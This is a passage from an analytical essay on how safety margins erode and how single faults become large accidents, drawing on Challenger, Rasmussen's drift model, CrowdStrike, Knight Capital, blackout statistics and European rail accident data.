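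The court and the accident investigators also differed in emphasis on whether the crew could have saved the aircraft. The court cited experts who believed the aircraft was recoverable at 35,000 feet, and held that a proper procedure would have let the crew respond correctly. The investigators, as Lacagnina quotes them, thought that by the time the captain returned, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation could perhaps have regained control. Both views can be true if the aircraft could physically have recovered but a crew without the right training was unlikely to manage it.

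Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Airbus objected in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the conviction contradicted the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions. Newsday (2026) reports that the appeals could prolong the case for years.

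## How a good safety record reduces safety margins

Before Flight 447, Airbus had listed 16 suspected speed-probe blockages, all of which ended in recovery without an accident. When a fault keeps happening, that is a reason to fix it, but the fix looks less urgent if the fault has not yet hurt anyone. An organisation that keeps treating such fixes as less urgent may slowly use up the margin that has protected it. Safety researchers call this drift, the gradual movement of everyday practice towards the limit of safe operation, in steps that each seem harmless. Skill loss and complacency affect the person at the controls, but drift can also involve designers, managers and regulators.

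### Rasmussen's model

The best-known model of drift comes from Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), which pictures daily work as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company fails financially. Beyond the second, staff have more work than they will accept. The third is the limit of safe operation. People constantly vary how they do their jobs, and Rasmussen compares these variations to the random movement of gas molecules. But managers press for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, so over time practice tends to move towards the safety limit.

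People may not notice that they are close to the safety limit, whereas a company soon knows when it is losing money and staff soon know when they are overworked. A hazardous system usually has several defences, so when one lapses, the others still hold and work continues as before. Skipping a check may be harmless as long as colleagues elsewhere do theirs, but the person who skips it cannot see whether they do. Rasmussen therefore expected defences to decay wherever cost pressure dominates. He thought safety campaigns could counteract this pressure, but only while the company kept them up.

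One of his examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely exceeded their loads, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Managers had also moved the ship to a different route and put its crew under time pressure, and the docking procedure had changed. Each decision seemed reasonable to the people who made it, but none of them could see how all the decisions combined.

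The model implies that if engineers widen the safety margin, people may adapt and use up the extra room. Safety then depends on what happens to those who cross the limit. If the new design makes loss of control more sudden or leaves less room for recovery, it can make the system less safe, because a given failure would do more harm than before.

In *Safety III*, a critique of the safety theorist Erik Hollnagel, Leveson (2020) argues that preventing accidents usually raises productivity rather than reducing it, because accidents are so disruptive and because operators who don't have to fear causing a tragedy can concentrate on efficiency. This may well be true over the life of a plant, but drift requires only that the savings arrive before the costs. Suppose skipping a check saves £25,000 a year and raises the annual chance of a £50 million accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The extra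 risk costs £45,000 a year on average, £20,000 more than skipping the check saves. Yet a manager who skips it for ten years has a 99% chance of seeing only the savings.

### The Challenger launch decisions

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings were meant to seal the joint. According to *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When tests and flights revealed damage, both increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

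The first warning came in a 1977 test, when the joint opened under pressure instead of closing. NASA engineers called for a redesign, but Thiokol did not think the movement would cause significant problems. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. By the end of 1982, NASA managers had accepted that the second ring might not seal if the first one failed. The joint therefore did not meet NASA's requirement for a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983. Several of them still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

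Two O-rings eroded on a space shuttle flight in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring had sealed in a laboratory test with 0.095 inches missing. Based on that 0.005-inch difference, NASA concluded in its problem report that the damage was no constraint on future launches.

A safety check was probably adding to the damage. Before each launch, technicians tested the joints for leaks with compressed air, and they had recently raised the pressure from 50 or 100 pounds per square inch to 200. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol suspected that the air was blowing holes in the protective putty that could let jets of hot gas reach the rings. The commission's flight-by-flight table shows erosion, heating or escaping gas at the booster seals on two of the first nine flights (the boosters from one of the nine sank) and on 12 of the next 15.

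In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains why the damage did not cause more alarm. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which persuaded engineers that they had solved the problem. Some of the worst damage occurred in circumstances so unusual that they seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed normal. Every mission also had anomalies in many other parts of the shuttle. NASA did stop flying to fix faults that looked clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule left no time to thoroughly study a problem the vehicle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' own analyses, so they tended to endorse the previous judgement at each review.

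Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. The case differs a little from Rasmussen's picture of people cutting corners to save time and money, because NASA's staff mostly followed their procedures and used them to move the limit.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected to the reasoning behind these decisions. Before Challenger's last flight, officials noted that gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius on an earlier flight, while a test ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. They called this a safety factor of three. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety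 factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

### What a clean record can show

Feynman also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. It was hardly possible to tell who was right from the 24 successful flights before the accident, because the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% by the engineers' estimate and almost 100% by the managers'.

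A simple rule gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible. If each run has the same independent probability *p* of failing, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, or one failure in about 3,300 runs. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a failure. For the 24 shuttle flights, the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 12%, or one loss in every eight or nine flights. Lowering the bound to one failure in ten million takes 30 million clean runs.

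The rule assumes that the failure rate stays constant, but drift would change it. If operators dropped a check 1,000 runs ago, only those 1,000 runs are direct evidence about how they work now, and the upper bound rises to 3 in 1,000. The rule also assumes that past runs resemble the next one. The booster joints were at about 31°F on Challenger's last launch, compared with 53°F on the coldest earlier flight. The bound also doesn't measure how much harm the first failure will do.

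In a very safe system, an increase in risk takes a long time to detect. Suppose an industry makes a million flights a year and averages one disaster per ten million flights. It has a 61% chance of going five years without a disaster. If the risk triples, that chance is still 22%, so five years without a disaster is only weak evidence that the risk hasn't increased.

### Ultra-safe systems

René Amalberti, a French safety researcher, calls a system ultra-safe if it has no more than about one disastrous accident per ten million events. In 2001 he argued that safety tends to stop improving near this level. The remaining accidents come from unusual combinations of events that are harmless separately. Investigating one accident therefore reveals little about the next, and reports of small incidents predict disasters poorly.

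Managers may respond with still more rules. Amalberti (2013), in *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management*, argues that this can make an organisation cope badly with events that no procedure anticipated. As procedures cover more situations, staff and managers rarely face difficult ones and lose the habit of making hard choices. Bainbridge makes a similar argument about automation. Amalberti's argument is plausible, but he supports it with general experience and does not compare accident rates before and after an organisation added rules.

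He also claims that an accident harms a very safe enterprise's image and chances of survival more than the same accident would have earlier in its history. An airline might collapse after a crash that it would once have survived, even if the crash killed no more people.

A precaution can also create a hazard, as happened with parking brakes on Norwegian trains. Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, describe an accident in March 2010, when an operator at the Alnabru shunting yard released a track brake by mistake and empty container cars rolled down to Oslo harbour. The rules required a parking brake on any train left for more than four hours, but the staff did not know this, and the yard had gone nearly forty years without a serious accident. In 1993, however, a driver had set off in a heavy locomotive with its parking brake still on. He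 stopped after about 10 kilometres and got out to release it. The locomotive then rolled away and hit a local train, killing several people.

### Incident reports and train drivers

When accidents become too rare to be a useful measure of safety, organisations often count incidents instead. On Norway's main railway lines, staff reported 2,722 incidents in 2002 and 15,995 in 2011. Elvik and Voll offer three possible explanations for the rise. Hazards may have been getting out of control, in which case accidents should eventually increase too. Staff may have become more alert and caught more hazards early, in which case accidents should decrease. Or staff may have become more willing to report the same events, perhaps because they had learned that reporting did not get them into trouble.

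To choose between these readings, Elvik and Voll looked at the number of accidents per reported incident. It fell sharply until 2007, which they took as a sign of better control, then levelled off at about one accident per 500 incidents. They considered the evidence inconclusive. The ratio is a poor test because it falls whenever people report more, even if the railway is no safer. Accidents did not rise along with the reports, which is better evidence. It counts against the first reading but does not help choose between the other two.

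There is more direct evidence that drivers adapted to safety equipment. From 2006 to 2011, trains passed nearly 700 stop signals a year on average. Most of these events were not dangerous, since the signal was usually faulty or had changed too late for the train to stop. Even when a train heads for an occupied section of track, several safeguards can still prevent a collision. An automatic system brakes the train on most lines, and traffic managers can phone the driver or, on electric lines, cut the power. Thousands of trains had passed stop signals since 2000 without causing a collision.

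Some drivers had come to rely on automatic train control (ATC) for braking. In a study by Phillips and Sagberg, quoted by Elvik and Voll, one driver said that "you use ATC now and then for automatic stopping". Railway managers had adapted too. A conductor checks the signal before a passenger train departs, but the railway had dropped this second check for freight trains many years earlier. Elvik and Voll attribute this partly to cost-cutting and partly to reliance on the later barriers.

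The evidence about drivers is limited to interviews in ten case studies, and nobody measured how many drivers relied on the system or how much later they braked. Elvik and Voll think most drivers who pass a stop signal are simply surprised by it, since a long route may have more than a hundred signals that are nearly always green.

Even when people rely on a barrier, the system can be much safer than it was before the barrier existed. Suppose that drivers on their own miss one stop signal in 1,000, and that the automatic brake fails one time in 100,000. If the two are independent, both fail once in 100 million signals. If drivers grow so careless that they miss one signal in ten, both fail once in a million. Their carelessness makes the railway a hundred times more dangerous than it could have been, but still a thousand times safer than it was without the brake. The danger is greatest if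 drivers bring the same habits to a line without automatic braking.

### Hindsight and continued improvement

Most accounts of drift begin with an accident. An investigator who knows which part failed can search the records and find a series of compromises that led to it. Rasmussen himself pointed out that people never follow rules exactly, so after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke one. The same search might find just as many compromises in an organisation that never had an accident, but nobody has a reason to do it.

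Challenger's main engines had worked perfectly, but Feynman asked whether investigating them in as much detail as the failed solid rocket booster would reveal the same slackening of standards, and he found that it did. NASA had originally required test engines to run for twice the time it certified. When some turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which removed the twofold margin. It then stopped treating a crack as a failure and counted only blades that had broken completely.

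Feynman's finding suggests that investigators had not simply invented the drift at NASA to explain the accident, and that drift can be common without ending in disaster. The engines became more reliable while the rules became looser. Of about 16 serious failures in testing and flight, 13 occurred in the first half of the engines' running time and three in the second. Feynman was not a neutral observer, since he already knew what had happened to the boosters, but the engines still show that safety margins can shrink while the failure rate falls.

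Long-term improvement is a second problem for the theory. Elvik and Voll's trend line shows accidents per train-kilometre on Norwegian railways falling by more than 80% between 1962 and 2011, with most types of accident declining by 3 to 5% a year. This would be hard to explain if practice always moved to the edge of safety and stayed there. Rasmussen's model can explain the decline if new barriers move that edge outwards faster than people use up the extra room, but then it no longer predicts whether accidents will become more or less common.

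Research on high-reliability organisations offers a more hopeful account of how people respond to success. It began in the 1980s with studies of organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Researchers found that people there treated small anomalies as warnings and expected to be surprised. *Errors and Failures* (Gilbert, Amalberti and colleagues, 2007) makes the related argument that errors are a normal part of how any complex system works, and that safety comes mainly from the ability of operators and teams to make up for them. Someone who departs from a written rule may therefore be keeping the system safe.

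This is a good reply to the idea that success *must* breed carelessness, but it has its own hindsight problem, because researchers chose these organisations for their good records. An organisation that is drifting towards failure can also have a good record if it has been lucky. Before the Challenger accident, NASA had completed 24 safe shuttle launches, each after an adversarial review open to everyone involved.

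To tell drift from harmless adaptation, researchers would have to define the safety limit before anything goes wrong, then measure how close ordinary operations come to it. On a railway, they could record the speed of every train as it approaches a red signal, including the trains that stop normally. If drivers brake later each year, their safety margin is shrinking. Researchers could then secretly disable the automatic brake in a simulator to see whether drivers can still stop without it. If drift has occurred, drivers who have had many trouble-free years with the system will overrun more signals in this test than they used to, but if the adaptation is harmless, they will notice and brake in time.

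Researchers could also rank many sites by how fast their margins are shrinking, publish the ranking, and wait to see which sites have the most serious near misses. If the ranking did not predict the near misses, the changes were probably harmless. Rasmussen's preferred remedy was for organisations to identify the limits of safe operation explicitly, show them to workers, and let workers practise near them, which would also make such tests easier.

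## How a single fault becomes a large accident

Lost skill, complacency and drift make people less likely to stop a failure in time. But the way a system is built can also turn a small fault into a large accident, even when operators are skilled and alert.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known version of this idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the accident at Three Mile Island. He sorted systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly they are coupled. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and few chances to pause or improvise. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait.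 A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly predictable ways. A nuclear plant has both properties, so Perrow expected occasional accidents in which several small failures combine faster than anyone can understand them. He called these accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they follow from the design.

Perrow also warned that safety devices can add interactions of their own. One example is the device that feathered the propeller of a healthy engine near Los Angeles.

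Perrow's theory is hard to test. He placed industries on his chart by his own judgement and acknowledged that there was no reliable way to measure either property. Investigators can find unexpected interactions after almost any disaster. The theory also includes no estimate of how often accidents should happen, so a long safe period does not refute it. It is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a prediction.

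### Common causes and the CrowdStrike update

Engineers often protect a system by installing spare copies of a part. If each of two copies fails once in 1,000 uses, and they fail independently, both fail together once in a million uses. But if 5% of each copy's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 20,000 uses, fifty times as often. A failure with such a shared cause is called a common-cause failure. The icing of all three speed probes on Flight 447 was one. A third identical copy would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

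Copies of the same software can all share one bug. The US security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike sends out new detection rules several times a day. According to its *Technical Details* (2024), the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and corrected it 78 minutes later, by which time the damage was widespread. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices.

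CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a miscount. In February 2024 the company had introduced a type of rule that could use 21 items of information, but the code on each computer supplied only 20. The rules used in testing and in the first releases accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never read it. One of the rules released on 19 July required the software to check that item, so it tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the rule because the checker was also designed for 21 items.

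The affected computers ran the same program with the same hidden flaw, and they received the trigger through the same channel at about the same time. They made up less than 1% of Windows machines, but Microsoft said the disruption was broad because many of them belonged to large organisations that run critical services.

Computers that were offline during those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were those running Linux or macOS, which do not use the file. The correction protected machines that had not yet received the faulty rules but did not repair those that had already crashed. Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand. By 29 July, the number of Windows machines online with Falcon running was back to about 99% of its earlier level.

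CrowdStrike now releases such rules in stages. If it had first sent the update to 1% of the 8.5 million devices and waited, it might have crashed only 85,000. But the rules of 19 July were meant to detect newly observed methods of attack, and the computers updated last would have waited longer for that protection.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The fault at Knight Capital, the trading firm in Srivastava and Sah's example, began on a single server and became expensive because the server acted so fast. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

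Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for turning on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

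On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million, slightly more than the figure Srivastava and Sah give.

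Knight's staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened but could not quickly find the source, because the account where the trades accumulated also held positions from elsewhere. They then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Undoing a recent change is often sensible, but here it made those servers run Power Peg as well. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

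The account had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit could have stopped the trading almost at once. Instead, the damage continued until Knight stopped sending orders. Knight bore the $460 million loss, but its trades also moved prices for other investors.

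Knight had installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. This did not expose the mistake, because the trading programme that used the code began only on 1 August. Releasing software in stages limits damage only if people use it at each stage. Knight had also had a warning the previous October, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise had ended. It fixed that problem but did not ask more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders.

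### Blackouts and power laws

Power grids fail often enough for researchers to study the sizes of their failures statistically. When a transmission line carries too much power, automatic protection disconnects it. The power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too. In August 2003, a cascade of failures cut off power to 50 million people in eight US states and two Canadian provinces (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, 2007).

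Over much of their range, blackout sizes roughly follow a power law, one kind of heavy-tailed distribution:

number of blackouts larger than *x* ∝ *x*^(−α)

If α is 1, blackouts above 10,000 megawatts are one tenth as common as those above 1,000. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, estimated α at 0.98 for the western grid from 22 years of records. The table compares their figures, scaled up to 200 years, with predictions from a power law and an exponential distribution. The power law uses an α of 1 and matches the recorded number above 500 megawatts. The exponential distribution matches the first two recorded numbers, but its large events become rare much faster as size increases.

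| Power lost | Recorded, per 200 years | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 500 MW | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Over 1,000 MW | 243 | 221 | 243 |
| Over 5,000 MW | 45 | 44 | 2 |
| Over 10,000 MW | 18 | 22 | 0.005 |

The exponential distribution predicts a blackout of more than 10,000 megawatts about once in 37,000 years. The rate estimated from the records is one every 11 years, though that estimate is based on only about two blackouts.

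Carreras and colleagues tested the power-law fit, counting a p-value above about 0.1 as good. For power lost, p was 0.68 in the west, 0.45 for North America as a whole and 0.04 in the east. For the number of customers cut off, all three fits were good. They blame the poor eastern fit on a shortage of large blackouts. That explanation is not very convincing, because a shortage of data usually makes a bad fit harder to detect, and the eastern test used twice as many blackouts as the western one. Even a good fit does not rule out other heavy-tailed distributions. The evidence for a heavy tail is much stronger than the evidence for an exact power law.

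The heavy tail makes mean severity hard to measure. Carreras and colleagues estimate that western blackouts of at least 100 megawatts average about 1,500 megawatts. With about five such blackouts a year, one year's average falls within 500 megawatts of that figure only 15% of the time, and a ten-year average does so only about half the time. Unless a new control system changed the average blackout size enormously, it would take decades of records to detect the change.

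Large blackouts also account for most of the harm. Carreras and colleagues roughly estimate that western blackouts above 1,000 megawatts did nearly three times as much total damage as those between 100 and 1,000 megawatts, if cost rises in proportion to the power lost. If cost rises faster, because large blackouts also last longer, they did about twelve times as much.

None of this shows that automation causes heavy tails. Losses from earthquakes, floods and epidemics have them too.

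### Systems tuned to expected hazards

In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed that heavy tails can result from good design. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* models a forest as a square grid in which each cell holds a tree or is empty. A spark is more likely to land in some places than others. If it hits a tree, it burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The designer arranges the empty cells as firebreaks to maximize the average number of surviving trees.

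The best layouts have many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. Fires are therefore usually small, but a spark in an unlikely place can burn a large area. Carlson and Doyle found that these layouts produced power-law tails in the distribution of fire sizes for several patterns of sparks, including some that did not follow a power law themselves.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose region *i* has a fire with probability *pᵢ* and receives an amount *rᵢ* of firebreak, and the size of a fire is proportional to 1/*rᵢ*. The average loss is then proportional to the sum of *pᵢ*/*rᵢ*. With a fixed total of firebreak, the designer minimises this loss by making *rᵢ* proportional to √*pᵢ*. A region with one hundredth as many fires as another therefore gets one tenth as much firebreak, and its fires are ten times as large.

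For example, a designer might have 11 units of firebreak to divide between two regions, one with 100 fires a century and the other with one. Each fire burns 110 hectares divided by the number of units in its region.

| | Equal firebreaks | Optimised firebreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a fire in the fire-prone region | 20 ha | 11 ha |
| Size of a fire in the other region | 20 ha | 110 ha |
| Total burnt per century | 2,020 ha | 1,210 ha |
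| Total burnt if both regions have 100 fires | 4,000 ha | 12,100 ha |

Optimising cuts the total loss by 40% and reduces the average size of a fire from 20 to 12 hectares, but the rare fire becomes more than five times as large. If the climate changes so that both regions burn equally often, the optimised forest loses three times as much as the unoptimised one. The worst failures can therefore become more severe while mean severity falls.

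Carlson and Doyle's forest is also very sensitive to flaws in the design. One tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire through to the next area. They suggest that computer networks similarly cope well with the loss of a connection but badly with a software bug. The CrowdStrike crash fits this description, though it happened 25 years later and nobody has shown that the theory's mathematics applies to it. Designers can protect against surprises by accepting a lower yield, for instance by planting fewer trees.

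*Re-inventing Willis*, a critique of several explanations of power laws, argues that a generalised version of the model yields a power law only because Carlson and Doyle put other power laws into it. The simplified version above has the same problem, since it assumes that fire size is proportional to 1/*rᵢ*. Carlson and Doyle regard the power law as the least important feature of their theory, and say that the forest is not meant as a realistic model of any particular system. The theory's claim about fragility is easier to defend, because any design that saves resources by neglecting unlikely hazards will do badly if those hazards become common.

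### How preventing small blackouts could cause large ones

Dobson and colleagues explain the same heavy tails differently. In their account, a cascade depends on λ, the average number of failures that each failure directly causes. If λ is below 1, cascades die out, and one initial failure leads on average to 1/(1 − λ) failures in total. That is 2 failures when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Cascade sizes follow a power law near the critical point, where λ reaches 1.

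Heavier loading brings a grid closer to its critical point, because each line has less spare capacity to take on power from lines that fail. In one model, each of 1,000 identical components fails if its load exceeds a limit. When the average load is 60% of the limit, large cascades are very unlikely. The critical point is an average load of 80%. At 90%, a small disturbance has an 80% chance of bringing down all 1,000.

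A grid can end up near its critical point without anyone choosing to run it there. Dobson and colleagues assume that demand for electricity grows by about 2% a year. While a grid has plenty of spare capacity, it has few blackouts, so its owners have little reason to strengthen it, and growing demand uses up the margin. Once the grid is overloaded, blackouts become frequent and engineers respond by upgrading the lines involved. The two pressures balance near the critical point. This resembles the drift in Rasmussen's model, where cost-cutting plays much of the role that growing demand plays here.

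They tested the idea in a simulation that slowly raised demand and slightly strengthened the lines involved in each blackout. Average loading settled at about 70% of the lines' capacity, and the blackout sizes resembled the North American records. In another run, they stopped overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded, as better day-to-day operation might. Small blackouts became rarer, but large ones became more frequent once the grid had adjusted. With fewer small blackouts, the simulated grid would also have received fewer of the upgrades that follow them.

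This result comes closest to showing that preventing small failures can raise the severe-failure rate, but it is a simulation. Dobson and colleagues say it is an open question how close real grids are to this balance. If upgrades after a blackout affect later blackouts, blackout records should show correlations over long periods. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, found moderate correlations in 15 years of North American data. The 2016 analysis, which used more data, found mild correlations in the eastern grid and weaker, inconclusive ones in the western grid. The western grid nevertheless fits the power law well, while the eastern grid fits it poorly for power lost.

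The heavy tail alone cannot show which theory is correct, because several mechanisms can produce one, as the survey *Complex Systems* (2011) points out. Dobson and colleagues note that other researchers also fitted Carlson and Doyle's theory to the North American blackout data. If heavy tails come from optimal design, preventing small blackouts need not cause large ones, but if they come from growing demand and delayed upgrades, a grid operator who prevents small blackouts also has to provide the spare capacity that those blackouts would have prompted someone to build.

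### Reliability and sharing

The Knight and CrowdStrike cases mainly support the claim that a given failure does more harm than it used to. A technician who misses one server, or a programmer who miscounts a list, can now cause enormous losses within minutes. This can happen even if people are as good at containing failures as before, because a fault that spreads faster and further leaves them less chance to contain it. Neither case shows that severe failures have become more common, and both faults could have spread even if the companies' software had not become more reliable.

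Reliability can still contribute indirectly to large accidents, because people are more willing to share a system that rarely fails. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have their own records system, which is down for one day in every 1,000. On an average day, one hospital has no access to its records. If they all move to a shared system that is ten times as reliable, it is down for only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, but every hospital then loses access at once.

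The number of hospital-days without records falls by 90%. Mean severity rises from about one hospital per failure to 1,000, and the rate of nationwide failures rises from practically zero to one every 27 years. Whether the hospitals are better off depends on how harm grows with the number of hospitals affected. If it grows in proportion, total harm also falls by 90%. If it grows with the 1.5th power, a rough figure Carreras and colleagues use for blackouts, total harm more than doubles. Harm could grow faster than the number of hospitals if patients can go to a neighbouring hospital when one system is down but have nowhere to go when all of them are. The same calculation applies to a fleet of robotaxis with the same software, or to many products built on one AI model.

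The rate of severe failures rose when the hospitals replaced 1,000 separate systems with a shared one, and they could have avoided much of that increase by updating the shared system a few hospitals at a time. Once they share a system, making it more reliable reduces severe failures in direct proportion, as long as they keep their paper forms and other backups.

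## Whether accidents have become more severe in rail and aviation

Railways and airlines have counted their fatal accidents for decades and have automated heavily in that time, so their records are a good place to check whether reliable automation makes accidents more severe. This requires separate measures of how often fatal accidents happen, how many people die in each, and how often very deadly ones happen.

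### Europe's railways

Andrew Evans of Imperial College London built the main data series on fatal rail accidents. He measures frequency as λ, the number of fatal accidents per billion train-kilometres, and severity as μ, the mean number of deaths per fatal accident. Multiplying the two gives the overall risk in deaths per billion train-kilometres.

According to a summary by PACTS, a British transport safety body, fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre in Europe fell by 5.6% a year between 1990 and 2019 (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 7.1), or 78% in total. By 2019 Europe could expect 3.89 of these accidents and 16.4 deaths a year, or 4.2 deaths per accident. *Fatal train accidents on Europe's railways* (Evans, 2011) had reported an average of 4.10 deaths per accident for 1990 to 2009, with no apparent long-term change. The two averages are close partly because they are based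 on many of the same accidents, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one.

The British record is longer. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) lists 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns between 1967 and 2019, which killed 321 people, an average of 3.96 per accident. The accident rate fell by 7.4% a year, and no such accidents occurred from 2008 to 2019. The fitted trend in deaths per accident is upward but not statistically significant.

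This evidence of constant severity is weaker than it seems because the deaths are unevenly spread across accidents. Of the 81 accidents, 37 killed one person, while the three worst killed 31, 35 and 49, over a third of all the deaths. Even with 53 years of records, the 95% range around the average of 3.96 deaths per accident therefore runs from roughly 2.4 to 5.6. A simple comparison could miss a doubling of mean severity between the first and second halves of the accidents.

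Even if the average number of deaths per fatal accident had doubled, European trains would still have become safer. Fatal accidents per train-kilometre fell by 78%, so each one would have to kill about 4.5 times as many people to return the death rate to its 1990 level. Evans's figures don't suggest a rise of that size.

Railway accidents that kill five or more people have also become rarer since 1980, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Report on Railway Safety and Interoperability in the EU 2024* (2024), which uses a database that Evans developed. There were none in 2018, 2020 or 2021, but five in 2022 and 2023, including the collision at Tempi in Greece, which killed 57 people. More recently, a high-speed derailment in southern Spain killed at least 39, according to The Independent's *Europe's deadliest train accidents in recent years*.

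It is hard to tell whether the improvement has stalled. The agency counted 18 fatal collisions and derailments from 2020 to 2022, whereas Evans's estimate for 2019 implies about 12 in three years. If the true rate had stayed at its 2019 level, the probability of 18 or more would be about 1 in 20. The agency also reports that the passenger death rate has stagnated, or even risen slightly, since 2017. These figures are a reason to watch the next few years, but they are weak evidence of a reversal.

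### What train protection changed

Automatic train protection brakes a train that is about to pass a red signal or is going too fast. If it works, accidents that begin with a missed signal should decline faster than the rest. In his 2021 update, as reported in ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021), Evans found that their share of fatal accidents fell from 40% in the 1990s to 21% in the 2010s, and credited the spread of train protection. (The PACTS summary of his analysis, from before the paper appeared in a journal, has the mix of causes unchanged.)

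At a decline of 5.6% a year, fatal accidents of all kinds were about two thirds rarer in the 2010s than in the 1990s. Given the shares, missed-signal accidents must have fallen by about 83%, and all others by a little under 60%. Train protection probably helped a lot, but other improvements more than halved the accidents that do not start with a missed signal. Other improvements also reduced accidents in Britain, where Evans counted 16 fatal accidents between 1967 and 1971 that automatic train protection could not have prevented, and one between 2007 and 2011.

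In one British series, automation did coincide with more accidents. Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles at level crossings rose from 16 in 1977–1981 to 30 in 1982–1986, and Evans suggests that replacing staffed crossings with certain types of automatic ones may have contributed. The number then fell to 20 and 14 in the next two five-year periods. These collisions killed an average of 1.39 people each, with no significant trend. If automatic crossings were to blame, they made accidents more frequent but not more severe, the opposite of the pattern people usually fear from reliable automation.

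Train accidents, such as collisions and derailments, account for about 3% of railway deaths, excluding suicides, according to Evans (2022) in *Rail Safety*. In the EU in 2024, nearly two thirds of the people killed on the railways were on the tracks without permission, and over a quarter were at level crossings, according to Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025).

### How one accident makes a trend

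Norway's railways have so few fatal accidents that a single one can change the apparent trend in severity. Elvik and Voll reconstructed the record from 1962 to 2011 and found 23 fatal train accidents with 81 deaths. Two accidents caused 46 of those deaths, 27 in 1975 and 19 in 2000. Fourteen of the others killed one person each.

The average number of deaths per accident appears to rise over the fifty years, but the trend is far from statistically significant. Elvik and Voll suspect that it comes from the accident in 2000, which was the only fatal one between 1997 and 2001, so the average for those five years was 19. The 1975 accident killed more people but raised its period's average less, because four other fatal accidents occurred in the same five years.

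There were 16 fatal accidents in the first 25 years and seven in the last 25. Apart from the two disasters, the accidents killed 1.67 people on average. If that average applied to both periods, mean severity rose from 3.25 deaths per accident to 4.14, an increase of 27%. Without the accident in 2000, it would have fallen from 3.25 to 1.67, a drop of almost half.

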